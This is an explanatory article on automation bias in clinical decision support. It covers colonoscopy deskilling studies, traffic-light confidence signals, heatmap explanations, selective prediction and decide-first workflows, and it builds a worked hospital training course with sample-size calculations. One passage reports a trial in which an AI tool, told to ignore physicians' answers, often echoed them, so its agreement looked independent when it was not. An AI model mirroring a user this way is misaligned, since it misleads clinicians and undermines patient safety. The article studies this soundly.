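The scenarios also differed in how much work a full check took. To find a dangerous medicine that the software had not flagged, students had to look up three medicines in the shorter scenarios and eight in the longer ones. If they had checked thoroughly in the short scenarios and given up in the long ones, they would have made more omission errors in the long ones. Lyell and colleagues found no such difference. When the alerts were faulty, students made omission errors in 79% of the short scenarios and 75% of the long ones.

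Students may seldom have looked up unflagged medicines, even when there were only three, or they may have looked them up but not recognised the problem. The paper reports errors but not how often students opened the reference, so its data can't distinguish between these explanations. Lyell and colleagues suspect that the long and short scenarios were too similar in difficulty to produce different error rates. They also cite human-factors research in which people who verified more made fewer commission errors, so checking seems to help.

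### Skill without the software

A check can expose only the errors that the clinician can recognise. In the 40-case example, if a less skilled clinician's checks exposed 40% of the remaining errors instead of 80%, preventing one error would take 750 minutes of checking instead of 375.

Training against automation bias can't prevent the errors that people would make without automation. The students in the prescribing experiment prescribed the dangerous medicine in 49% of scenarios without alerts, even though the researchers had told them that nothing was checking their prescriptions and had advised them to use the drug reference. If training had completely stopped them from relying on the alerts, their omission errors with faulty alerts would have fallen from 78% to 49%, and only better prescribing skills could have reduced them further. The British breast screening readers tested by Taib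 and colleagues had a median sensitivity of 71% without AI on the cancers that the software missed, so even with no influence from the software, a typical reader would have missed more than a quarter of those cancers.

Sánchez reports that knowledge gaps contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and that training aimed only at the biases has had inconsistent benefits. A clinician who distrusts an AI diagnosis but can't think of a better one is like the Estonian students who rejected ChatGPT's wrong answers and then failed to solve the puzzles.

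#### Unaided detection after routine use of AI

Using AI routinely may also weaken the skills clinicians need to check it, which researchers call deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software at the end of 2021. The software then switched on or off automatically by date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

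Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the software arrived. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points, so the apparent loss is about three-quarters of the usual gain from using AI.

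The doctors had not used the software for long. The study counted 734 examinations with AI, about 39 per doctor, but left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software was introduced. They had probably started to look less carefully, since it is hard to believe that such experienced doctors forgot how to recognise an adenoma after so few examinations with AI. Rogelberg (2025), writing in Fortune, reports that Romańczyk was surprised by the results and speculated that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible.

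The study was observational, and all four centres introduced the software at about the same time. The researchers had no similar centres without the software for comparison, so they could not rule out that detection would have fallen that winter anyway. Sánchez lists seasonal variation, longer-term trends and changes in patient mix as possible explanations, and notes that three months of data can't show whether a loss lasts.

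The recorded differences between patients do not explain the fall in adenoma detection. Patients examined after the software arrived were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The unadjusted odds of finding an adenoma were 0.73 times those before the software arrived, and 0.69 times after the researchers adjusted for factors including age and sex. Other differences could still matter, especially since the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

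It is also unclear how much the fall mattered for patients. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed, from 0.062 per examination before to 0.063 after. But they were so rare that the study could have missed a rise or fall of nearly half.

#### A second study found no lasting loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm the polyp's type.

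The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after it was removed, which was not a significant difference. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it. After the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start (1.03 times as high). Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last, but the doctors apparently did not learn to find more polyps from working with the software.

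This result is reassuring but does not refute the Polish one. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI in the last phase, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also detected no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Three of the less experienced doctors did only 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

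The two estimates for experienced doctors are also statistically compatible. Their odds of detection after AI was introduced were 0.93 times the earlier odds in Norway (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12) and 0.69 times in Poland (0.53 to 0.89). Both results are consistent with a modest loss, although the studies measured detection differently. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss another study, in which detection without AI did not decline over three years. But doctors may have improved for other reasons over that time, which could hide a loss.

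These findings give hospitals reason to measure how well their staff perform without the software, because training them to check more will achieve less if their unaided performance is falling. The findings do not establish that AI makes clinicians worse at their jobs. Neither study measured how often doctors found polyps that the software had missed while it was running, which is the skill that checking requires.

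### How long the lesson lasts

After an early failure in the spacecraft experiment, trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. If the same number applied to the clinician with 40 cases a day, trust would recover in half a working day. With 2% of the advice wrong, an error would occur once in 50 cases on average, so the clinician would usually have regained trust well before the next one.

The participants kept checking after their trust had recovered, but the session lasted only two hours. The Polish colonoscopy study covers a more relevant period, although it did not involve training against automation bias. If its result is real, three months of part-time AI use changed how doctors with decades of experience searched the bowel, and a habit learned on a short course may be no more durable than theirs.

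Further failures might remind people that the aid can be wrong. Reichenbach and colleagues found that trust fell again when the aid gave a second false diagnosis at the end of the two-hour session, but it fell less than after the first. They ended the session there, so they could not observe any effect on checking. Each further failure may therefore reduce trust by less, but we don't know whether the effect on behaviour also weakens.

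The lesson probably also fades fastest among the clinicians who checked least to begin with, because they see fewer errors, and each error a clinician recognises is a reminder that checking is useful. In the 40-case example, a clinician who checks everything will come across a wrong item about every day and a quarter, while one who checks four random cases a day will come across one only every 12 or 13 working days.

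## Pairing training with changes to the software and the workflow

Clinicians gradually forget what they learn on a course, but software can repeat a warning every time it gives advice. It can also explain its advice, withhold advice that is probably wrong, or hide all advice until the clinician has made a decision. Each change reduces how much trained clinicians have to remember to do, but none works unless they pay attention.

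### Warning signals for individual cases

Clinicians who are warned only that the software makes mistakes still don't know which cases to check. The group that ran the two Pakistani trials tested a more specific warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026 that had not yet been peer reviewed. All 72 physicians had already taken a course on LLMs, so the trial measures what the warning adds to training.

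The physicians diagnosed six vignettes and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice on three of the vignettes contained planted errors. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a rating of its advice on the current case, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

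Under the registered plan for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average sets the colour of the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is at or above that figure but under 100%, and green only if all three models are completely confident.

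Averaging helps when one model is badly calibrated, but not when all three make the same mistake. One of the three, GPT-5.1, also wrote the advice. The trial may have made its task unusually easy, because the researchers inserted the errors, and GPT-5.1 could rate them as claims it would not have made. It would probably rate its own mistakes as more likely to be correct, so the light may miss more errors in ordinary use than it did in the trial.

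A wrong rating may lead a physician to reject correct advice marked red, or to accept wrong advice marked orange or green with less thought. Suppose, as an invented example, that physicians catch half of all wrong advice when they have no signal. With the signal, they catch 80% of the wrong advice marked red but only 20% of the rest, because they check it less. If the light turns red for 80% of the wrong advice, they catch 68% overall. If it turns red for only 30%, they catch 38%, which is less than they would catch without the signal. The signal helps them catch more wrong advice only if it marks more than half of it red.

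The trial's score is an average over all six cases, so it already accounts for any good advice that physicians rejected because of the rating. But half of the advice was wrong, so the average probably overstates the benefit in a clinic where most advice is right. This trial and the group's 2025 trial used different versions of ChatGPT and different physicians. Comparing the 7.6 points here with the 14.0 points that physicians lost to flawed advice in the earlier trial is therefore weak evidence that the signal halves the harm. Syfrah (2026), a website that tracks clinical trials, lists a target of 50 participants for the newer trial, but 72 took part. The larger number is not a problem if the researchers settled on it before seeing any results.

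Physicians saw both the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case rating, or neither, so the trial can't show which helped. An older aviation experiment suggests that information about the individual case matters. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid for detecting and handling ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw continual updates of the aid's confidence. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer ice-related stalls and a more accurate idea of how often the aid was right.

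The pilots who received the updated confidence signal were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it did not work. They could do this because they soon saw from the aircraft's behaviour whether they had chosen well. Clinicians seldom get such quick feedback on a diagnosis, so a confidence signal may help them less.

This kind of signal reduces the number of cases that need close attention, but clinicians still have to do the checking. In the Pakistani design, physicians also see the rating only when they open the advice. Because green requires complete confidence from three models, much of the correct advice probably gets an orange light. If most cases are orange, clinicians may stop noticing the light.

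### Explanations

Clinicians might be able to spot the software's bad reasoning if they could see why it reached its conclusion. The US Food and Drug Administration has encouraged developers to make the logic of their models as transparent as possible for this purpose. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this idea by giving 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants vignettes of patients with respiratory failure, as described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

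An AI model rated how likely it was that each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the areas of the chest X-ray that most influenced the rating. Without AI, clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them.

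Jabbour and colleagues also built models with deliberate biases. One rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. Healthcare Dive reports that heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of those points, which was not statistically significant.

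The biased models' heatmaps gave a strong clue that their ratings were unreliable, since a bone outside the lungs is poor evidence of pneumonia. But a clinician had to look at the heatmap, know that it showed what had influenced the model, recognise that the highlighted area was irrelevant, and disregard the model's rating. Training could teach clinicians how to read a heatmap, but they would still have to repeat these steps for every case, and people can look at contradictory evidence without taking it in.

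Written explanations from language models give clinicians specific claims to check against the patient's notes. Step-by-step reasoning has helped radiologists diagnose vignettes more accurately than when the model gave only an answer, although a gain in overall accuracy can come from accepting more right answers as well as from rejecting more wrong ones. But physicians were much more willing to follow wrong answers that came with a supporting citation, and persuasive but wrong explanations misled medical students. Explanations may improve results when the advice is usually right, but they are a poor safeguard against wrong advice.

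### Withholding doubtful advice

Software that can detect when its advice is doubtful could withhold that advice instead of marking it red. Engineers call this selective prediction. Simulations of it usually assume that clinicians who get no advice on a case will decide as they would have without any AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states.

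Each clinician assessed nine patients with respiratory failure and decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. A patient could have any combination of the three conditions, or none. Clinicians assessed the first three patients without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw every AI prediction, right or wrong. For the remaining 134 clinicians, the system withheld some predictions and showed a message that the model "defers to you" in place of each one. The table covers only the decisions where the system had identified the AI's prediction as potentially harmful.

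| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI was deferring | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed nearly all of the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. Accuracy with the deferral message was not significantly lower than without AI, but missed treatments rose significantly, from 31% to 42%. Jabbour and colleagues point out that missing a treatment may harm patients with this condition more than giving an unneeded one. A design that looks safer on accuracy alone could therefore be worse for patients than using no AI.

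Greater reluctance to treat would not by itself explain the increase in missed treatments, because it would also have reduced unneeded treatments, which stayed at about the no-AI level. Discrimination (d′), calculated as before, was about 0.75 without AI, 0.10 when clinicians saw the harmful predictions and 0.43 when the system withheld them. Withholding the predictions therefore reversed only about half of the loss in clinicians' ability to tell who needed treatment.

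Everyone in the experiment did the cases without AI first, so tiredness or haste later in the survey may explain part of the rise in missed treatments, which was nearly the same in both groups. Jabbour and colleagues also compared each form of AI with the no-AI cases but not with the other form, which leaves some doubt about whether 55% is a real improvement on 50%. On the other hand, the withholding worked better than it could in a hospital, where a system would let some wrong predictions through. The researchers had looked up the correct diagnoses, so their system withheld every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the predictions it withheld were right.

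Clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, which would be an ordinary omission error. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that conditions with a visible prediction came to mind more easily than those without one.

A brief instruction did not stop clinicians in the deferral group from missing more treatments. Before continuing, each of them had to confirm that a withheld prediction implied nothing about the patient and that they should make their own assessment.

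Experience with decision support may help. Among the 78 participants who had used such software in practice, missed treatments rose by only 2 percentage points with the deferral message, compared with 13 points among the 181 who had not. But Jabbour and colleagues did not design the study to compare these groups, and the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians. The researchers suggest that formal training could reduce missed treatments, but nobody has yet tested this. A natural test would be to give clinicians practice cases in which the withheld condition turns out to be present, since practice with missed faults worked in the spacecraft simulator.

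### Deciding before seeing the advice

The software can also hide its advice until the clinician has committed to an answer, which the clinician can then keep or change. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* uses this procedure with chest X-rays that may show a collapsed lung. Doctors first say whether they see one, or that they are unsure and would order a CT scan. They then see the same X-ray with the AI's markings and say whether they would order the scan and whether the AI changed their decision.

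Having clinicians search for evidence before they see the software's output helps with commission errors, because they have no advice to rely on during the search. It should also help with omission errors, because the absence of a flag can't lead them to stop searching early. Clinicians who know that the software will check the case afterward might still search less carefully.

Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before making their own judgment. The researchers had expected to see less of this effect in experienced clinicians. Physicians deferred especially strongly when they saw a language model's explanation first. This is evidence that the order affects reliance, but it doesn't show that deciding first leads to better decisions, because people who defer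 more also accept more correct advice.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the decisions US physicians made when using a customised version of GPT-4 in one of two ways, randomly assigned by session. In one, 27 physicians could use the AI's analysis from the start. In the other, 43 physicians first answered using conventional resources, then gave the AI the case and their answers before keeping or revising those answers. In both, the AI could compare its analysis with the physician's and comment on where they disagreed.

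Physicians who decided first scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the AI first scored 85%. The difference between the two final scores was not significant (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of deciding first to 7.6 points in favour of seeing the AI first), but the trial was large enough to detect only differences of about 10 points or more. Physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which affect patients most directly, and that difference was significant.

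The researchers planted no errors, so these results don't show that deciding first fails to prevent over-reliance. The AI alone averaged 87% and the physicians averaged 75% without it, so accepting more of its advice would usually help. Deciding first makes people hold on to their own answers more, which protects them from wrong advice but can also lead them to reject correct advice. That drawback grows if the software improves and the clinicians do not. Measuring how much deciding first protects against wrong advice would require a trial with planted errors in some cases.

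Some physicians' answers got worse after they saw the AI's advice, even though most of the advice was good. Among those who decided first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8% of all cases). Unless a department records the first answer, it can see that the final answer was wrong but cannot tell whether the AI caused the error.

#### When the software follows the clinician

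Having the physician decide first created another problem in this trial, because the physician's answer influenced the AI. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases, half from each group. The AI's own list of diagnoses contained all three of the physician's in 48% of cases when it had received the physician's answer, compared with 3% when it had not. The researchers had told the AI to disregard the physician's answer, but it sometimes did not.

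A physician who sees the AI agree with them will probably take this as independent support, but the AI may only be repeating what the physician entered. Physicians cannot detect this by paying closer attention, because the screen looks the same either way. The software can prevent it by producing and storing its analysis before it receives the physician's answer.

#### Time and acceptance

Deciding first took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 seconds for seeing the AI first, but the difference was not significant. Six physicians assigned to decide first sometimes departed from the instructions, for example by giving the AI the case without their own answers. When Everett and colleagues excluded them, the average rose to 723 seconds, 92 more than in the other group, and the difference became significant. At that rate, someone who saw 40 such cases in a day would need about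 an extra hour.

Those six were 14% of their group, in a one-hour session with a facilitator present. More people would probably skip the step on a busy ward. The software could enforce the step by locking the advice until the clinician enters an answer, but a clinician in a hurry could enter any answer to unlock it.

Physicians in the trial liked both ways of working. Of those who decided first, 98% enjoyed using the tool and 95% said they would use it in daily work, almost the same as in the other group. Everett and colleagues caution that people who volunteer for a study of AI are likely to favour it already. Participants were also paid and had no patients waiting.

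Some software shows its output before clinicians can reach their own judgment. A polyp detector, for example, marks possible polyps while the camera is moving, so the doctor would have to do the examination twice to complete an unaided one first. A hospital could reserve some examinations for unaided work, which would help maintain and measure skill but would not protect the patients examined with the software on.

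### Why patient-safety specialists rank training low

Patient-safety specialists often rank remedies for error by how little they depend on people's memory and attention. Forcing functions, such as a connector that fits only the right tube, rank highest. They make an error impossible or stop the work until someone takes a required step. Redesign and automation usually come next, followed by checklists and reminders, with written rules and training near the bottom.

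The ranking of redesign above training rests largely on engineering experience and a simple argument. A connector that doesn't fit the wrong tube protects patients even when staff are tired or new, while training helps only if staff have taken the course, remember it and have time to apply it. This argument is persuasive, and the evidence that warnings work poorly against automation bias fits it well. But the argument doesn't establish how much better redesign works for any particular error, and studies that compare the two directly seem to be rare.

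Studies of electronic health records offer some indirect support. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a systematic review of hospital research, covers changes such as new default options and more visible information. Of the 24 changes tested, 19 (79%) improved the delivery of care, as did 13 of the 14 that remained after the reviewers excluded studies with a high risk of bias. Improvements of any size counted, and hospitals may be less likely to publish changes that failed. Most of the changes affected how clinicians ordered medicines, fluids and laboratory tests, where the designers knew which choice they wanted clinicians to make.

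Antibiotic prescribing offers a more direct contrast. *Nudging Health Care Providers' Adoption of Clinical Decision Support* cites a meta-analysis in which education did not lastingly reduce inappropriate prescriptions. It also cites a large randomised trial in which prescribing for respiratory infections fell from 19.9% to 3.7% among clinicians who saw how they compared with their peers. That fall is a change over time in one group, so part of it may have happened without the feedback. Peer comparison also works by persuasion and does not redesign the task. The contrast therefore shows only that a single course may achieve little without continuing feedback, which is a narrower claim than the one implied by the ranking.

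#### What a forcing function can force

The ranking fits automation bias less well than it fits a misconnected tube, because designers can only block errors they can describe in advance. If the software could reliably detect its own wrong diagnoses, designers would correct them instead of stopping clinicians from accepting them. Automation itself also ranks high, and automation bias is a side effect of the decision support that hospitals often install to prevent errors that training had failed to prevent.

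A designer can force clinicians to complete a step, such as recording an answer or opening a reference. *Rationale and protocol for a cluster randomized pragmatic clinical trial* describes a trial of treatment for cancer patients who smoke. The record system places a referral over the order screen, and the clinician must either acknowledge it or give a reason for opting out. This works well for making a referral the normal choice. It is less suited to checking whether advice is sound, because clinicians can give a poor reason, as some of the prescribing students did.

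The measures in this section therefore belong at different levels of the ranking, and lower than their designers might like. Generating the AI's analysis before it receives the clinician's answer needs no attention from anyone. Locking the advice until the clinician enters an answer doesn't ensure that the answer is careful. A traffic light is a reminder and an explanation gives the clinician more to read, so both depend on the clinician's attention. Withholding advice stops people from following it, which is why unneeded treatments returned to their no-AI level, but clinicians still have to find the conditions that the software no longer flags.

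#### Why keep training all the same

Training remains necessary partly because clinicians have to understand these measures. They need to know that an orange light is not approval and that a withheld prediction carries no information about the patient. The instruction in the selective-prediction experiment was not enough to teach the point about withheld predictions, but a hospital that gives no instruction has little reason to expect better results. Clinicians are also more likely to treat the locked screen as an obstacle, and type anything to unlock it, if no one has explained why they should decide first.

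The best evidence for a warning signal also comes from people who had already taken a course. The Pakistani trial had no untrained physicians, so it did not test what would happen if a hospital installed the traffic light without the training. The signal might work just as well alone, or physicians might need the course to know what to do when the light turns red.

Many hospitals buy their software and can't change how it presents advice. They may be able to ask the vendor for a confidence signal or a setting that hides advice at first, but they could wait years for it, and an update might remove it. In the meantime, a department can teach its staff and ask them to record a first impression before opening the advice, even if the software doesn't require it.

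The main objection to keeping training is that managers may use it to avoid more expensive changes, because it is cheap and easy to document. A record that everyone attended a course can also shift the blame for an error onto the clinician who followed the software. This is a good reason not to accept training as the whole response to a known fault. If a department knows that its software misses a certain kind of fracture, it can teach its radiologists about the fault this week. It should also report the fault to the vendor and have a second person read the relevant images until the vendor has fixed it.

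## Building, testing and maintaining a training programme

The following example uses an invented hospital and made-up figures to show how to build such a course step by step. The hospital has bought software that reads chest X-rays, mainly to help emergency doctors at night, when no radiologist is on site. The software outlines any area that looks abnormal and labels it, for example as pneumonia or collapsed lung. If it finds nothing, it leaves the image unmarked.

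Experiments support some of the steps in the table, but none of them tested the whole procedure.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| List the software's functions and measure its errors locally | Judgement, with indirect support from the spacecraft simulator, where people distrusted only the function that had failed |
| Choose the evidence to check for each function | Judgement |
| Practise on misses, false alarms and wrong labels, mixed with right advice | Experiments with students, each covering one kind of failure |
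| Answer before seeing the advice | Experiments on how the order affects reliance, not on training |
| Give feedback on each case | Experiments that included feedback but did not test it separately |
| Set a pass mark that counts both kinds of error | Arithmetic and judgement |
| Retest months later | Judgement |
| Watch overrides and missed errors in use | Judgement |

### Finding out how the software fails

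The hospital first runs the software on 1,000 of its past X-rays. Radiologists who have not seen the output decide what each image shows, using later scans and the patients' notes. They find an abnormality in 200 of the images. The software misses 20 of these abnormalities and gives another 18 the wrong label. It also marks 64 of the 800 normal images as abnormal.

| What the software shows | How it can be wrong | How often | What the doctor should check |
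|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | An abnormality is present | 20 of 756 unmarked images (2.6%) | The whole image in a fixed order, including the tops of the lungs and the area behind the heart |
| A mark | Nothing abnormal is there | 64 of 244 marked images (26%) | Earlier X-rays of the same patient, or a second view |
| A label | The abnormality is real but has the wrong name | 18 of 244 marked images (7%) | The patient's history, temperature and blood tests |

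The output is wrong for 102 of the 1,000 images, so the vendor could fairly advertise 90% accuracy. That figure is little use to a doctor, because about a third of the marked images have a false mark or a wrong label, while only 1 in 38 unmarked images contains an abnormality. The course should give doctors separate error rates for marked and unmarked images.

The course should also teach doctors to check behind the heart, where the software missed eight of the 20 abnormalities that the radiologists had found (40%). Elsewhere it missed 12 (7%). The course should not present 40% as a precise figure, because with so few cases the true miss rate behind the heart could be anywhere from about 22% to 61%.

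All the checks in the last column use evidence that doesn't come from the software. They also have to be practical on a night shift. If an earlier X-ray takes five minutes to load, the hospital should fix that before it runs the course.

### Building and running the practice cases

The hospital can take its practice cases from the errors it found in the audit. Two radiologists first look at each image without the software's output, and the hospital drops any abnormality that neither can see, because missing it wouldn't show that a doctor relied too much on the software.

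The remaining cases go into separate sets for practice, the final test and a later retest, so that nobody sees the same image twice. Each set has 40 images, with four misses, four false alarms, four wrong labels and 28 correct outputs. The sets include every kind of failure because, in the earlier experiments, people who practised on one kind did not become more careful about another.

Some of the software's correct outputs should be surprising, such as a mark on a faint collapsed lung that most emergency doctors would overlook. Otherwise trainees may conclude that they are right whenever they disagree with it.

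Some of the wrong outputs should match mistakes that doctors are likely to make on their own. Separately from automation bias, AHRQ lists confirmation bias, in which clinicians may examine an output less closely when it supports what they already suspect. If a doctor mistakes heart failure for pneumonia and the software does the same, deciding before seeing the output gives no protection, because there is no disagreement to prompt a second look. Only the routine check of the patient's history and blood tests could expose the error.

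In the practice sessions, 30% of the software's outputs are wrong, about three times the rate in ordinary use. The hospital should tell trainees this and remind them of the real rates, or they may overestimate how often the software errs.

For each image, the doctor records what is abnormal and where, sees the software's output, and then keeps or changes the answer. Immediate feedback gives the correct answer, identifies the evidence that would have settled the question, and shows whether any change was an improvement. Doctors also need feedback when the software is correct, since they may not otherwise learn that they rejected good advice.

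The answers doctors give before seeing the software's output also show what else they need to learn. A doctor who misses collapsed lungs at that stage needs teaching in how to read chest X-rays, which more practice at doubting the software won't provide.

### A pass mark with two parts

A single score would hide over-reliance, because a doctor who accepts every output gets 28 of the 40 test cases right, and that 70% would pass many courses. To pass the hospital's test, a doctor may therefore follow no more than three of the 12 wrong outputs and reject no more than three of the 28 right ones. Rejecting the output for an unmarked normal image means reporting an abnormality that isn't there. A doctor who rejects every output meets the first limit but exceeds the second.

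The limits are a matter of judgement. They depend on how much harm each kind of error does and, as in the break-even example, on how often the software is wrong. If missing a collapsed lung is far more dangerous than doing an unnecessary scan, the hospital could allow a few more rejections of correct advice. It should set the limits before anyone takes the test.

Twelve wrong outputs are too few to measure one person's reliance accurately. A doctor who generally follows 40% of wrong outputs has a 23% chance of following three or fewer in the test, which is within the first limit. One who generally follows 25% has a 35% chance of exceeding that limit. The test is good enough to decide who should have more practice, but not to certify that a particular doctor is safe to use the software alone.

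### How many doctors a fair test needs

Good scores after the course don't show that the course produced them. To find out whether it did, the hospital can train its doctors in two waves. It randomly chooses half of them to take the course first, tests everyone, and then trains the rest. This gives the hospital an untrained group for comparison, and every doctor still takes the course.

Suppose untrained doctors make commission errors on 40% of the false alarms and wrong labels, and the hospital wants to be able to detect a fall to 25%. It chooses the usual two-sided significance level of 5% and a power of 80%, which means an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size if it is real. If every response were independent, the number needed in each group would be:

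responses per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.40 − 0.25)² ≈ 149

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance level and power. The middle bracket measures how much the responses vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference the hospital wants to detect.

Several responses from one doctor are not independent, because someone who follows one wrong output is more likely to follow the next. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the number of responses by the design effect:

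design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of wrong-advice cases per doctor, and ρ is the correlation between one doctor's responses. With three cases each and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.4. The hospital then needs 149 × 1.4 ≈ 209 responses in each group, from about 70 doctors. The same correction would raise the earlier estimate for the missing trial from just over 50 physicians per group to about 75.

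| Wrong-advice cases per doctor | Doctors needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 149 |
| 3 | 70 |
| 8 | 45 |

The hospital's test has eight cases with false alarms or wrong labels, so it needs 45 doctors per group. Each additional case would reduce that number by less. Even with unlimited cases, the test would need about 30 doctors per group, because the hospital can't learn how much other doctors differ by collecting more answers from the same ones. The correlation of 0.2 is also an assumption. If it were 0.4, a test with three cases would need about 90 doctors per group instead of 70.

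Omission errors need a separate sample-size calculation because the test has only four misses. To detect a fall in omission errors from 40% to 25%, the hospital would need about 60 doctors per group.

#### Checking for extra rejections

The harder task is to show that the course has not made doctors reject too much correct advice. Suppose 10% of the advice is wrong, and the course makes doctors follow wrong advice of every kind 15 percentage points less often. If both kinds of error do equal harm, the benefit disappears once doctors reject correct advice 1.7 points more often. If following wrong advice does three times as much harm as rejecting correct advice, the benefit disappears at 5 points.

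With 45 doctors per group, each judging 28 correct outputs, the trial could reliably rule out only a rise of about 8 percentage points or more in how often doctors reject correct advice. This assumes that untrained doctors reject 10% of correct advice and that the correlation is again 0.2. Ruling out a rise of 5 points would take about 130 doctors per group, and ruling out a rise of 1.7 points would take more than 1,100. A hospital could therefore find a clear fall in commission errors and still not know whether the course had done more good than harm.

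Most emergency departments are also far too small for such a trial. One with 30 doctors, split into two groups of 15, could reliably detect a fall in commission errors only if the rate dropped from 40% to about 16% or lower. It could join several other hospitals that use the same software and share cases and a pass mark with them. If it has to test alone, it should report the range of effects consistent with its results, because a non-significant result from 30 doctors does not show that the course failed.

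### Retesting and monitoring

The hospital retests its doctors three months after the course, using the third set of images. The interval is a guess, since the experiments that showed a benefit from practice lasted only hours. If doctors do worse than in the first test, the hospital should look at each kind of error separately. A department whose doctors still question marks but have stopped searching unmarked images needs only a short refresher on missed abnormalities.

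The retest must use past images, because planting a wrong output for a current patient could injure that patient. When the vendor updates the software, the hospital should repeat the audit before it retests anyone, because the failures covered in training may have disappeared and new ones may have appeared.

Between tests, the hospital can track the override rate, the share of marks that doctors dismiss or relabel. If the software still performs as it did in the audit, a doctor who made no mistakes would override about 34% of marked images. A rate of 5% would suggest that doctors are accepting nearly everything, and a rate of 70% that they are dismissing many correct marks. But a rate of 34% would not prove that doctors are relying on the software appropriately, because they could be overriding the wrong marks. Each month, a radiologist should therefore reread a random sample of the accepted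 and overridden marks without seeing the software's output.

Override rates can't measure omission errors, because the doctor has nothing to override when the software leaves an image unmarked. If a patient has a CT scan within a few weeks of an unmarked X-ray, the hospital can check at little cost whether the scan shows something that the software and the doctor both missed. This check finds errors only in patients who have a later scan, and they are often the sickest.

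Random rereading avoids that problem but is slow. A sample of 100 unmarked images contains two or three missed abnormalities on average. If a radiologist rereads 100 images a month, the hospital will have about 32 missed abnormalities after a year. That is enough to estimate, to within about 17 percentage points, the share that the emergency doctors caught. A sudden decline in that share could go unnoticed for months.

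### Published teaching methods

Hospitals can use an existing framework for some of the teaching. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) proposes DEFT-AI (diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and recommendation for AI use), which structures the conversation between a supervising doctor and a trainee who has used AI on a case. The supervisor asks how the trainee reached the diagnosis and what part the AI played, then asks for the supporting evidence. After giving feedback and teaching, the supervisor recommends how the trainee should use AI in future.

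The framework aims to do more than prevent automation bias. Abdulnour and colleagues also worry about "never-skilling", in which trainees who rely on AI from the start never learn to reason through a case, and "mis-skilling", in which trainees learn the wrong thing from AI errors. They cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from a language model. Their article is a review, so it doesn't test whether DEFT-AI reduces such errors. The limited search that found no randomised trials of training for clinicians also found none of DEFT-AI.

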